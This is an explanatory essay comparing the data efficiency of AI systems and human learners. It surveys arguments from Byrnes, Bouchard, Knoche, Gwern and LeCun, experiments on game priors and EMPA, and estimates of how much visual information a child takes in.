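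Human and machine learners also have to meet different standards. Twenty hours may be enough to pass a driving test, but new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a company with thousands of cars can't accept a novice's crash rate. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay by the AI sceptic Yarrow Bouchard, quotes a 2023 interview in which Sutskever said that his Tesla seemed to do everything but still had "a long way to go in terms of reliability". The last improvements take the most data because the remaining failures are rare. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles to meet it 100 times. A good human driver can often handle such a situation the first time, and holders of the second view think machines lack this ability.

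People who learn to drive in 20 hours don't start from nothing. By 16, they have spent years judging distances, riding in cars and guessing what other people are about to do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety and studies how the brain learns, agrees that it's unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data. He proposes a fairer test, in which a machine spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching YouTube and reading books, then gets 30 hours of real driving with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no known general learning algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it by now, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

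This is a better argument than the mileage comparison, because it assumes a machine with the same kind of background as the teenager. But it relies on what companies haven't done, and they may have held back because a network that could learn to drive in 30 hours might need a data centre to run, which would make it useless in a car. The Hardware 4 computer in Tesla's cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is more than 3,000 times larger. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of performance, so a company that has to use a small network makes up for its size with more miles of driving data.

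Byrnes doesn't accept that memory is the obstacle, or that the algorithm exists but takes too much compute to run. He has a point about memory, because a company could train a huge network in a data centre and then train a small one to imitate it. The small network might need a lot of examples, but the large one could generate them. The compute explanation is harder to dismiss. Even Kimi K3 has only about a thirty-fifth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so developers would need a far larger network to run Byrnes's test at full size. Until somebody does, the driving comparison can't show whether AI does worse because its learning method is worse or because its network is smaller.

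### Operating a robot from a distance

Patel's robot example avoids some of these difficulties. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, often with hand-held controllers and a view from the robot's cameras. Patel says people can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robotic arm within hours. If so, the machines' motors and cameras are already good enough for a lot of useful work, and the missing part is software that can do the operator's job. He also says companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks.

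The operator has a lifetime of practice handling objects, so the objection about prior experience applies here too. But a robot arm has different joints, reach and strength from a human arm, and the operator usually can't feel what it touches. Adjusting to that within hours is impressive even with decades of experience. The size of the onboard computer also matters less than in a car. If a person can fold laundry through a robot over a network connection, a large model in a data centre could send the commands instead, since a short delay does little harm.

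Patel gives no sources for the few hours of training or the millions of hours of demonstrations. He also argues that robotics would already be worth tens of trillions of dollars if AI learned as efficiently as people. That is hard to believe as stated, because robots would still be expensive, break down and have to be safe around children. His narrower point, that people adapt to an unfamiliar machine faster than software does, is more plausible.

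Robots seem to need less data once they've had broad training. Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained V-JEPA 2, a model based on LeCun's ideas, on more than a million hours of internet video, about ten times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how an arm's movements affect what the camera sees. With no further training, the system could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings.

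Sixty-two hours is fairly close to what a human operator might need, although moving an object from one place to another is much easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. In a discussion under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard named V-JEPA 2 as possible progress on learning from video but wanted to hear from independent experts, because the published claims were Meta's own.

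### How the same premise leads to opposite forecasts

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current AI lacks something basic that brains have, but they draw almost opposite conclusions about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered, and he offers the human brain as proof that it can exist. He expects it to become the basis of a new kind of AI that needs "frighteningly little training compute" by the standards of language models, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card can provide. If he's right, a small group could go very suddenly from an unimpressive prototype to a system more capable than people, without years of data-centre construction to warn everyone else. He bases this forecast more on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs than on the brain's data efficiency.

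Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. The essay's main example of slow learning is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each would take 18.5 years to play. It then played against versions of itself for 60,000 years of game time, by Bouchard's count. Someone playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

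DeepMind's published details of AlphaStar's training imply about 13,300 years of self-play, not 60,000, which would reduce Bouchard's ratio to about 600. But 23 years is a deliberate overestimate of human practice. For a professional with 10,000 hours of practice, the ratio would be more than 10,000 even with the lower self-play figure. A fairer criticism is that AlphaStar began with no general knowledge, so its training time is weak evidence of how quickly a broadly trained system could learn StarCraft.

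Bouchard also uses the game to argue that learning quickly is part of having a skill. StarCraft players keep inventing strategies, and some of the best suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the small pool of players at its level met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. AlphaStar couldn't learn theirs in return. Bouchard thinks such a program has the advantage in a five-game match but would lose that advantage over 100 games in a month. A lot of work is like the longer contest, because competitors, customers and regulations all change. In-context learning only partly solves this problem, because what a model learns that way doesn't last.

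Later results have weakened part of Bouchard's case. Bouchard claimed that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. OpenAI's account of the cycle double cover proof contradicts that if the proof is correct. Bouchard also cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that increasing reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. But rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 came less than a year later without any such increase, so developers must have found ways to improve their models that use less electricity.

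Bouchard's point about missing data has held up better. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, so a learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as a trainee therapist may be unable to get them.

How soon human-level AI arrives may depend on how many separate discoveries it needs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: planning tasks within tasks, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard says there that nobody can tell whether human-level AI is 30 years away or 120. Such uncertainty makes odds below 1 in 1,000 hard to justify unless the problems are largely independent. If researchers had a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem by 2032, independently of the others, their chance of solving all six would be 0.07 per cent. But the odds would be much higher if a better learning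 method solved data efficiency, continual learning and generalisation at once, as it might. Byrnes expects a discovery of roughly that kind.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives a reason to doubt that the discovery will be so compact. The essay estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, and concludes that current AI designs are very crude by comparison. Progress could be slow if most of those decisions matter for learning, because researchers may have to make many improvements before they match the brain. But the size of the genome is also consistent with most of them concerning things like breathing and hunger, in which case the part that does the learning could still be simple.

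Even if AI does need a new method, it may not be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how big an advance the method would have to be. It dates modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer design behind today's language models to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and models that reason at length to 2024. If efficient learning requires an advance about as big as one of these, the intervals between them suggest it could arrive within a few years, but if it requires one as big as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, this history gives no reason to expect it soon.

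Forethought expects rapid progress even if models keep needing a lot of data for each field. In its forecast, scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research, and AI systems then improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre. They become expert in thousands of other occupations only later, as they learn from data about each. On this view, slow learning would delay AI therapists and factory workers but would not prevent a sudden jump in AI research. The forecast depends on data covering AI research well enough, and Bouchard considers research one of the least predictable jobs.

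### Laboratories founded to find a better method

Some investors are funding the search for a better method. The laboratory Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with a reported $180 million to look for more data-efficient AI. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, which explains why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested, Cahn argues that "there is only one Internet", that AI companies have run out of it, and that data now limits progress more than computation does. The laboratory takes the data efficiency of living things as its guide, and its name alludes to a more biological machine.

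The founders are the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, aged 25 and 26 when Cahn wrote, and Aidan Smith, who had worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink. They plan to hire talented young people who might otherwise do doctorates, pay them much more than a university would, and let them pursue ideas that could take years to work. Cahn contrasts projects lasting five to ten years with the plans of scaling companies, which he thinks look one or two years ahead. He says people in the research camp believe human-level AI is two or three breakthroughs away. His account is an investor's case for the company. It describes the people and the aim but gives no learning method or experimental result.

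Two of the researchers who see a fundamental gap have also started companies. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on world models, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In his 2025 interview, Sutskever said he had ideas about why people generalise so well but couldn't discuss them freely. Such commercial secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether anyone is close to a better method.

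Dean has left Google too. Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google* reports that he and his long-time collaborator Sanjay Ghemawat announced a start-up called Discovery Loop in August 2026, with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a founding investor. Its stated purpose is to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Those could include ways to learn from less data, but this purpose is much broader than Flapping Airplanes' and is as close to the plan to automate AI research as to the search for the brain's method.

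## The view that prior knowledge, size and training choices explain the gap

Samuel Knoche disagrees with Byrnes and Bouchard's shared view that current AI lacks something basic. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues that most of the gap comes from comparing learners that differ in what they already know, how large they are and which resource their training was meant to save. He thinks researchers already know roughly how to close the rest, mostly with techniques that save data by using more computation.

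Knoche doesn't say how much of the gap each cause explains, because he thinks the answer depends on the comparison. He suspects the size of the computer in the car matters most in driving, but he puts more weight on people's prior knowledge in video games.

### What players know before a game starts

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the value of this knowledge by comparing how people played several versions of a game. The player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The versions had the same layout and shortest route but different graphics or controls. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They were told only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys.

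| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hid the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders were hidden and no two looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
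| Plain blocks sat among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues were masked together | 20 | 40 |

Players had used the pictures to guess what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. With every visual cue masked, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was, because some players quit and there was a 30-minute limit.

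Players did worst when the most general cues were removed: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group similar things at three to five months, long before they can quickly recognise particular objects. General assumptions like these could fit into a small genome.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. They had to use a smaller game because the one people played was too hard for it. Plain blocks, decoys and hidden platforms made no significant difference to the agent, since it had never relied on knowing what such things meant. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its network treats similar patterns alike wherever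 they appear, which is itself a small prior.

These results show that prior knowledge matters a lot, but not that it explains the whole gap. In a pilot study, 40 people finished a simple game with about 3,000 key presses, and another 40 needed about 6,500 when the graphics were disguised. The agent took about 4 million on either version, so disguising the game cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The players still knew that things fall and what arrow keys do, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

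Prior knowledge can also mislead. When Dubey and colleagues gave people a game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, the players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. People learn quickly when a new task matches their expectations, and most games do because people design them.

### Giving human concepts to a machine

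Researchers can also test the importance of prior knowledge by building it into a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this with an agent called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA starts with built-in knowledge that the world contains different kinds of objects, that objects affect each other on contact, that some chase or flee, and that games have conditions for winning and losing.

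The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each. Everything on the screen was a plain coloured block, so neither people nor machine could recognise a key or a monster by sight. EMPA describes each possible set of rules as a short program and uses Bayes' rule to judge which set best explains what it has seen:

probability of the rules given the play ∝ probability of the play given the rules × prior probability of the rules

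The system learns more by planning how to bring together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. It tries to win by simulating the likely results of its moves under the most probable rules, then picking a promising sequence of moves.

EMPA gives every set of rules the same prior probability, so its advantage comes from which rules it can consider. For a game with ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets, but if each observation eliminated half of the remaining sets, about 125 observations would be enough to find the right one. A neural network with random parameters has to search a far larger range of possible behaviours, most of which have nothing to do with objects or goals.

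The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per move. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about finding a key while avoiding monsters, people and EMPA could finish within 500 moves. DDQN needed 100,000 moves to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

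One commenter on Knoche's essay cited this study in support of it. Another objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so its success isn't evidence about deep learning. The reply was that the study shows how much of people's efficiency comes from what they already know, since a known learning algorithm can match them if it starts with similar knowledge.

EMPA's results show that human-like assumptions can be enough for human-like learning speed in these games. But EMPA and DDQN differ in learning method as well as prior knowledge. EMPA infers explicit rules and plans with them, while DDQN gradually adjusts a network's parameters. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed badly on many games, even though it kept its built-in concepts. Someone who thinks brains have a better learning method could therefore cite EMPA as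 an example of one.

EMPA also had an easier task than people in some ways. It received a list of the objects and their positions, not an image, and the games were written in the same programming language it used for its guesses. The researchers leave open whether this approach would work in an environment that didn't match the agent's assumptions so closely, and whether a neural network could learn such assumptions from experience.

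### In-context learning as evidence

Large language models are a more direct test, because they are neural networks and pretraining has given them a lot of knowledge. Knoche points out that a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or follow a software project's own conventions after reading some of its code. He compares this with a child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at a striped animal. The child learns the word at once because years of experience have taught it what animals are.

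When a model learns in context, each layer combines information from different parts of the input, and the numbers it passes on come to represent the new task. In a 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that this process approximates the gradual error correction used in training, but other researchers dispute that.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) gives several cases in which networks seem to learn about as much from small amounts of data as people or animals do. In a 2023 experiment, models translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book and a small set of other materials. Translating into English, the best model scored 44.7 for textual similarity, and a person who had learned from the same sources scored 51.6. The model had almost no prior knowledge of Kalamang, but it knew a great deal about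 other languages and about how grammar books work.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that neural networks are bad at learning from a few examples in general. But it doesn't explain why the model needed trillions of tokens to become good at it, when a person who can learn from a grammar book has encountered only a few hundred million words. Knoche answers that the person also benefited from evolution and a childhood of seeing, touching and moving, while most of the model's knowledge of the world had to come from text.

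Patel's argument about later skills is harder to answer, because a pretrained model already has plenty of prior knowledge. Knoche agrees that models still need a way to move what they learn in context into their parameters without damaging what is already stored there. He differs from Patel here mainly in thinking that researchers already have a fair idea of how to do it.

### Developers had little reason to save text

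Knoche also argues that current models may use data badly because developers had little reason to use it well. Web text was cheap and plentiful, so it was usually more economical to improve a model by adding new text than by getting more out of each page. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on a correspondingly larger amount of new text, but developers with enough new text have usually preferred to use that.

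He gives two examples of what researchers can do when they try to use fewer resources. In one, by Lee and colleagues (2026), a model first trained on patterns from simple grid programs, in which the colour of each cell depends on its neighbours. Each sequence followed a different hidden rule, so the model practised working out rules from examples. After about 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

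Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to generate one from the other. They then added new documents produced by this model to the training data. On question-answering tests, this achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. The method didn't need a stronger model to learn from, but it required extra computation to find the pairs, train the document-generating model and produce the new text.

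Both methods seem useful, but neither comes close to closing a 100,000-fold gap. If every new technique made learning 1.6 times more efficient, closing the gap would take about 25 of them, and their gains would have to multiply fully. Improvements of this size can explain a large part of the gap only if prior knowledge and brain size account for most of it.

Knoche measures size by the number of adjustable connections. He takes the brain to have about 150 trillion synapses and Anthropic's Claude Mythos to have 10 trillion parameters, a rumoured figure. The brain is then 15 times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. AI companies have plenty of text but limited computation, so they save computation by training smaller models on more text. A brain has only a lifetime's experience to learn from, but larger networks need less data, so evolution could compensate by making the brain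 large.

Knoche doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections. Researchers have proposed many rules that real nerve cells might follow, but so far none works better than the standard calculus-based method on large AI models. Inborn rewards such as curiosity may help more. DeepMind's Agent57, which rewarded itself for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a test set, including several that earlier systems had failed at because points were so rare. But Agent57 played for far longer than people do, so its scores are better evidence that curiosity makes hard games learnable than that it makes learning as fast as a person's.

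Byrnes replied to Knoche that he doesn't believe the brain is an enormous language model, though he called the idea "a story that hangs together". He argued that the brain keeps learning throughout life and that the circuits of its outer layer look nothing like a transformer's layers. He also thinks brains never learn by pure imitation, the way a model does when it predicts the next word. These differences are real, but they don't show that the brain's method uses less data.

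The two also disagree about how a machine would do in Byrnes's driving test, which gives it a general education and then 30 hours of real driving. Knoche gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing system that plans using a learned world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. This version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's onboard computer. Even then, it would have had several hundred times as much driving as a learner driver gets.

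### Gwern's proposal

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, has a more radical explanation based on size and training, though he labels it "unlikely". He began his essay in April 2024 and was still revising it in June 2026. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, calls him the first person outside OpenAI to anticipate the potential of large language models, which is one reason his theory got more attention than most.

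He suggests that brains are extremely large networks that train hard on very little data, and that this makes them good at generalising and bad at remembering details. Language models are small for the amount of data they process, and he thinks they rely too much on memorised facts and shortcuts, which work well on common questions but fail on unusual ones.

The proposal builds on an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, researchers trained a small network on arithmetic problems until it had memorised every answer, but it still failed on nearly all the problems it hadn't seen. When they continued training for much longer, it sometimes began to solve those too. A common explanation is that training also penalises large parameters. Memorising many separate answers takes large, precise parameters, while a general rule for arithmetic can work with smaller ones, so the network eventually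 switches from memorising to using the rule.

Gwern thinks developers could cause this change deliberately in a very large model. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. His method repeatedly raises it until the network jumps out of its current solution, which he calls "catapulting", then lowers it so the network can settle into a new one. An oversized network should have more routes from a poor solution to a good one. The training text has to be small, varied and free of repetition, so that memorising it helps as little as possible.

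If brains learn this way, Gwern argues, several puzzles have the same explanation:

- People need much less data than language models but forget most of what they read, while a large model can memorise whole pages after one pass.
- Adults remember almost nothing from early childhood, perhaps because the brain kept reusing the connections that held those memories.
- Children develop in spurts and sometimes get temporarily worse at something before they improve, much as a network's errors jump each time the learning rate rises.
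- Tiny changes to an image can make a network misidentify it but rarely fool people. Some theoretical work suggests that networks need to be at least 100 times larger to resist such changes.
- Some people with extraordinary memories struggle with abstraction. Kim Peek could memorise books as a small child but couldn't explain many common proverbs.

The idea fits an impressive number of facts, but Gwern devised it with such puzzles in mind, prompted by an article on childhood amnesia. Most of these puzzles have other possible explanations. The cases of extraordinary memory are rare and often involve brain damage, which could affect memory and abstraction separately.

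Gwern also describes how to test it. Researchers would collect the hardest 0.1 per cent of arithmetic problems for existing models and keep them out of training. They would then train models with his method and with the usual one, and compare how quickly each improves on those problems with more training. His method might do worse at first, even on average, but should improve faster and eventually overtake the other. They could then examine the network to see whether it had learned a real procedure for arithmetic. A similar test would use images designed to fool classifiers, and he thinks a small network might be enough for that.

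The full version would have around 100 trillion parameters and train on about 100 million words. Each pass through that text would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The computation xAI used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 6,000 passes. However, the steps would have to happen one after another, so adding more chips wouldn't speed them up much, and finding the right settings could take many failed attempts. Nobody has tested the idea at close to this size, and Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in large ones.

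### Why this view predicts no cheap shortcut

If Knoche or Gwern is right, machines could learn from far less data, but each example would take more computation. Gwern's network would use about 1,000 times as many parameters on each token as Kimi K3. Knoche expects future systems to spend extra computation on planning, practising in learned world models and going over old experience.

Knoche therefore rejects Byrnes's forecast that a single gaming graphics card could train human-level AI, and thinks training would take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best such card provides. This matters for governments because they can monitor large data centres much more easily than home computers. He is less sure about running a finished model. Developers often train small models for longer than usual to keep running costs low, so a human-level model might run on a home computer even if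 it couldn't be trained on one.

The prediction that saving data will require more computation describes only a tendency. Knoche acknowledges that the grid patterns in Lee's experiment saved both. He expects savings of both to become rarer as researchers find the easy ones, but that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

Knoche's claim that nothing major is missing is also closer to Bouchard's view than it sounds. Both include continual learning in their lists, Knoche as unfinished work alongside world models, and Bouchard as an unsolved problem on the way to human-level AI, alongside learning from video. One commenter on Knoche's essay said that the ingredients exist but no leading language model combines them, so the gap is solved only in the sense that transformers were solved 20 years before anyone published them.

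Knoche thinks that even if nobody combines them, AI could replace many workers while remaining 100 times less data-efficient than people. He expects people to keep an advantage where wages cost less than collecting data and training and running a model, and in work that changes too quickly for training to keep up.

### Where the three views disagree

The case for scale, the case that the brain uses a better method, and Knoche's case lead to different answers to four questions.

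Knoche estimates how much data people learn from by counting everything a child sees and hears, which makes the total comparable to a large model's training text. Gwern thinks most of that input is too repetitive to add much. The less of it people need, the stronger the case that brains have a better learning method.

The case for scale depends on computation being able to replace data wherever companies can't buy enough examples. Knoche's argument depends on this too, because he attributes much of the gap to the brain's size. Patel objects that, according to a standard scaling law, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error.

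Brains reactivate memories during sleep, and some machines practise in a learned world model. If such offline learning accounts for much of people's efficiency, engineers may be able to copy it by using more computation. If it contributes little, Knoche loses one of his main ways to close the remaining gap.

Byrnes thinks the brain performs so little computation that a learning method needing far less than current ones must exist. Knoche thinks the brain's trillions of synapses make it a larger learner than any current model. If so, its 20-watt power use may reflect the efficiency of nerve cells as hardware more than the way the brain learns.

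## How much data a person learns from

The word count leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Knoche argues that the total, with this included, is as large as a language model's training text. If so, people are much less remarkable learners than a 100,000-fold gap suggests. LeCun uses a similar calculation to argue that machines should learn from video.

### Measuring what the eyes send

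LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave the best-known version. The optic nerve carries signals from each eye to the brain along about a million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

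That is 1,150 terabytes. He put a language model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child had therefore received more than 50 times as much data as the model. On these figures, a baby receives as much data as the model in about 300 waking hours.

The weakest number here is the 10 bytes per fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They showed films of natural scenes to isolated retinas, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded from seven types of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Anything in a cell's firing that changed from one showing to the next had to be noise, so they subtracted it from the total variation to get the information about the scene. Each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. For the whole nerve of about 100,000 fibres,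 this came to 875,000 bits a second, or just under 9 per fibre. A human retina has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second.

LeCun's 10 bytes are 80 bits, about eight times too many by this measure. He has since lowered the figure to one byte per fibre (LeCun, 2025), and he kept that in *World Models* (2026). He also raised the model's training text to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. These changes cut the child's lead from more than 50-fold to about 1.3-fold, though he still concludes in his slides that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model.

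The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so counting both in full counts much of the information twice. A reasonable guess is that the second eye adds 20 per cent. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds:

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

To compare this with text, we need the information in the text, not the size of the file. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, since readers can guess most letters from the ones before. A token averages about four characters, so for a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, somewhat larger than DeepSeek's:

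40 trillion tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 1.6 × 10^14 bits

By this estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain 15 times as much information as the model's training corpus contains. If we measure the corpus by its file size instead, at two bytes a token, the ratio is about 4. Hearing and touch would add to the child's total.

### How far the estimate can move

The measured rates per fibre collected in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* range from about 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells. Zheng and Meister put the maximum at about 100 bits a second, which would require constant, unusually strong stimulation.

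Koch and colleagues also treated every cell as sending separate information, which they acknowledged isn't strictly true. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured how much information cells share in salamander retinas shown natural films. Two neighbouring cells usually shared little, but each cell shared some information with more than 100 others, and the retina as a whole sent each piece of visual information about ten times. If human retinas do the same, the child receives only slightly more information than the text contains.

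The result changes even more if we measure further into the brain. According to *The restless brain*, only about 10,000 bits a second reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive. Zheng and Meister looked at what people can do with information and found a rate of about 10 bits a second across many activities. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, or 10 bits a second at one bit per character. The record holder for memorising strings of ones and zeros recalled 1,467 digits after five minutes of study, or just under 5 bits a second.

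| What the estimate counts | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 rate, both eyes in full | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200 times as much |
| 100 bits per fibre, the ceiling | 120 million | 2.4 × 10^16 | 150 times as much |
| 10 bits per fibre | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times as much |
| 2 bits per fibre | 2.4 million | 4.8 × 10^14 | 3 times as much |
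| 10 bits per fibre, each message sent ten times | 1.2 million | 2.4 × 10^14 | 1.5 times as much |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | 1/80 as much |
| Information that people can act on | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/80,000 as much |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 16 million, and with the lowest, the gap is again about as large as when we count words. Better recordings from the retina would narrow the range in the upper rows, but we still wouldn't know which row to use. We need to know how much of the incoming information changes what the child knows later, and nobody has measured that.

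The bottom row is probably too low for this purpose, because people may also learn from things they never act on or notice, as when a baby gets used to how objects usually look. Zheng and Meister consider this objection but think such learning adds very little. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up among vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of 180. A brain that adapted perfectly to this range would have learned log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same statistics hold in every part of the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

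That is a good argument about the basic statistics of scenes, but it covers only a small part of what people learn by looking. A child also learns to recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of kinds of objects, and learns how cups behave when they fall. We can infer little about how many bits this learning takes from the two bits for the angle of lines.

### Whether repetition is worth anything

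Gwern thinks most sensory input is so repetitive that it adds little information. When someone sits in a room staring at a computer screen, the optic nerve sends millions of bits every second, yet almost nothing changes. He adds that estimates of an image's content are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small networks can learn to handle images. In systems that draw pictures from written descriptions, the part that processes the text is often far bigger than the part that draws.

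We can put rough numbers on his objection. If a scene is worth 1,000 tokens and a child sees a completely new one every second, the child takes in 200 billion tokens over 200 million waking seconds, or 1/200 of the 40 trillion in the text corpus. With one new scene every ten seconds, the total is 20 billion, or 1/2,000 of the corpus. Both totals are much larger than the child's few hundred million tokens of language, but still far smaller than the corpus.

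*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records LeCun's reply that redundancy is exactly what self-supervised learning needs. In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict a hidden part of its input from the rest, as a language model does with the next token. A film of random static contains a huge amount of information in Shannon's sense, but no system could learn anything from it, because no part helps predict any other. In a film of a ball rolling behind a sofa, the earlier frames help predict the later ones, and a system that learns to predict them has learned something about objects.

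LeCun is right that a learner needs predictable patterns, but repeating most of them eventually adds little. A child learns less from the thousandth ball that rolls behind a sofa than from the first few. So the amount of useful visual data must be well below the raw total, though probably well above the 10 bits a second that people can act on. The raw total also deserves little weight because, if the amount of visual data were all that separated children from machines, developers could easily close the gap. According to LeCun's own slides, users upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes, which is as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

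### People who grow up without sight or hearing

People born blind offer a more direct test of whether humans learn quickly mainly because they take in so much sensory data. They miss most of the data in the estimate, because the optic nerve has a million fibres and the auditory nerve has only about 30,000 per ear. If the volume of data were the main reason, they should be much slower at learning in general. Gwern and Byrnes both argue that they aren't, and that this counts against using the volume of sensory data to explain human intelligence.

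For blindness, research largely supports them. Withagen and colleagues (2013) found that blind ten-year-olds did better than sighted ones on tests of short-term and working memory, such as repeating a list of numbers backwards. Landau and Gleitman found in the 1980s that blind children learned even words like "look" and "see", and gave them sensible meanings. When told to "look up", one blind child reached upwards with her hands.

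Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth about the appearance of animals. Their answers about size, shape and skin texture largely matched those of sighted people. Their answers about colour differed most, even though colour is the easiest of these to put into words, so they had probably not simply memorised what sighted people told them. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This suggests that people can learn a lot about the visible world from very little data about it.

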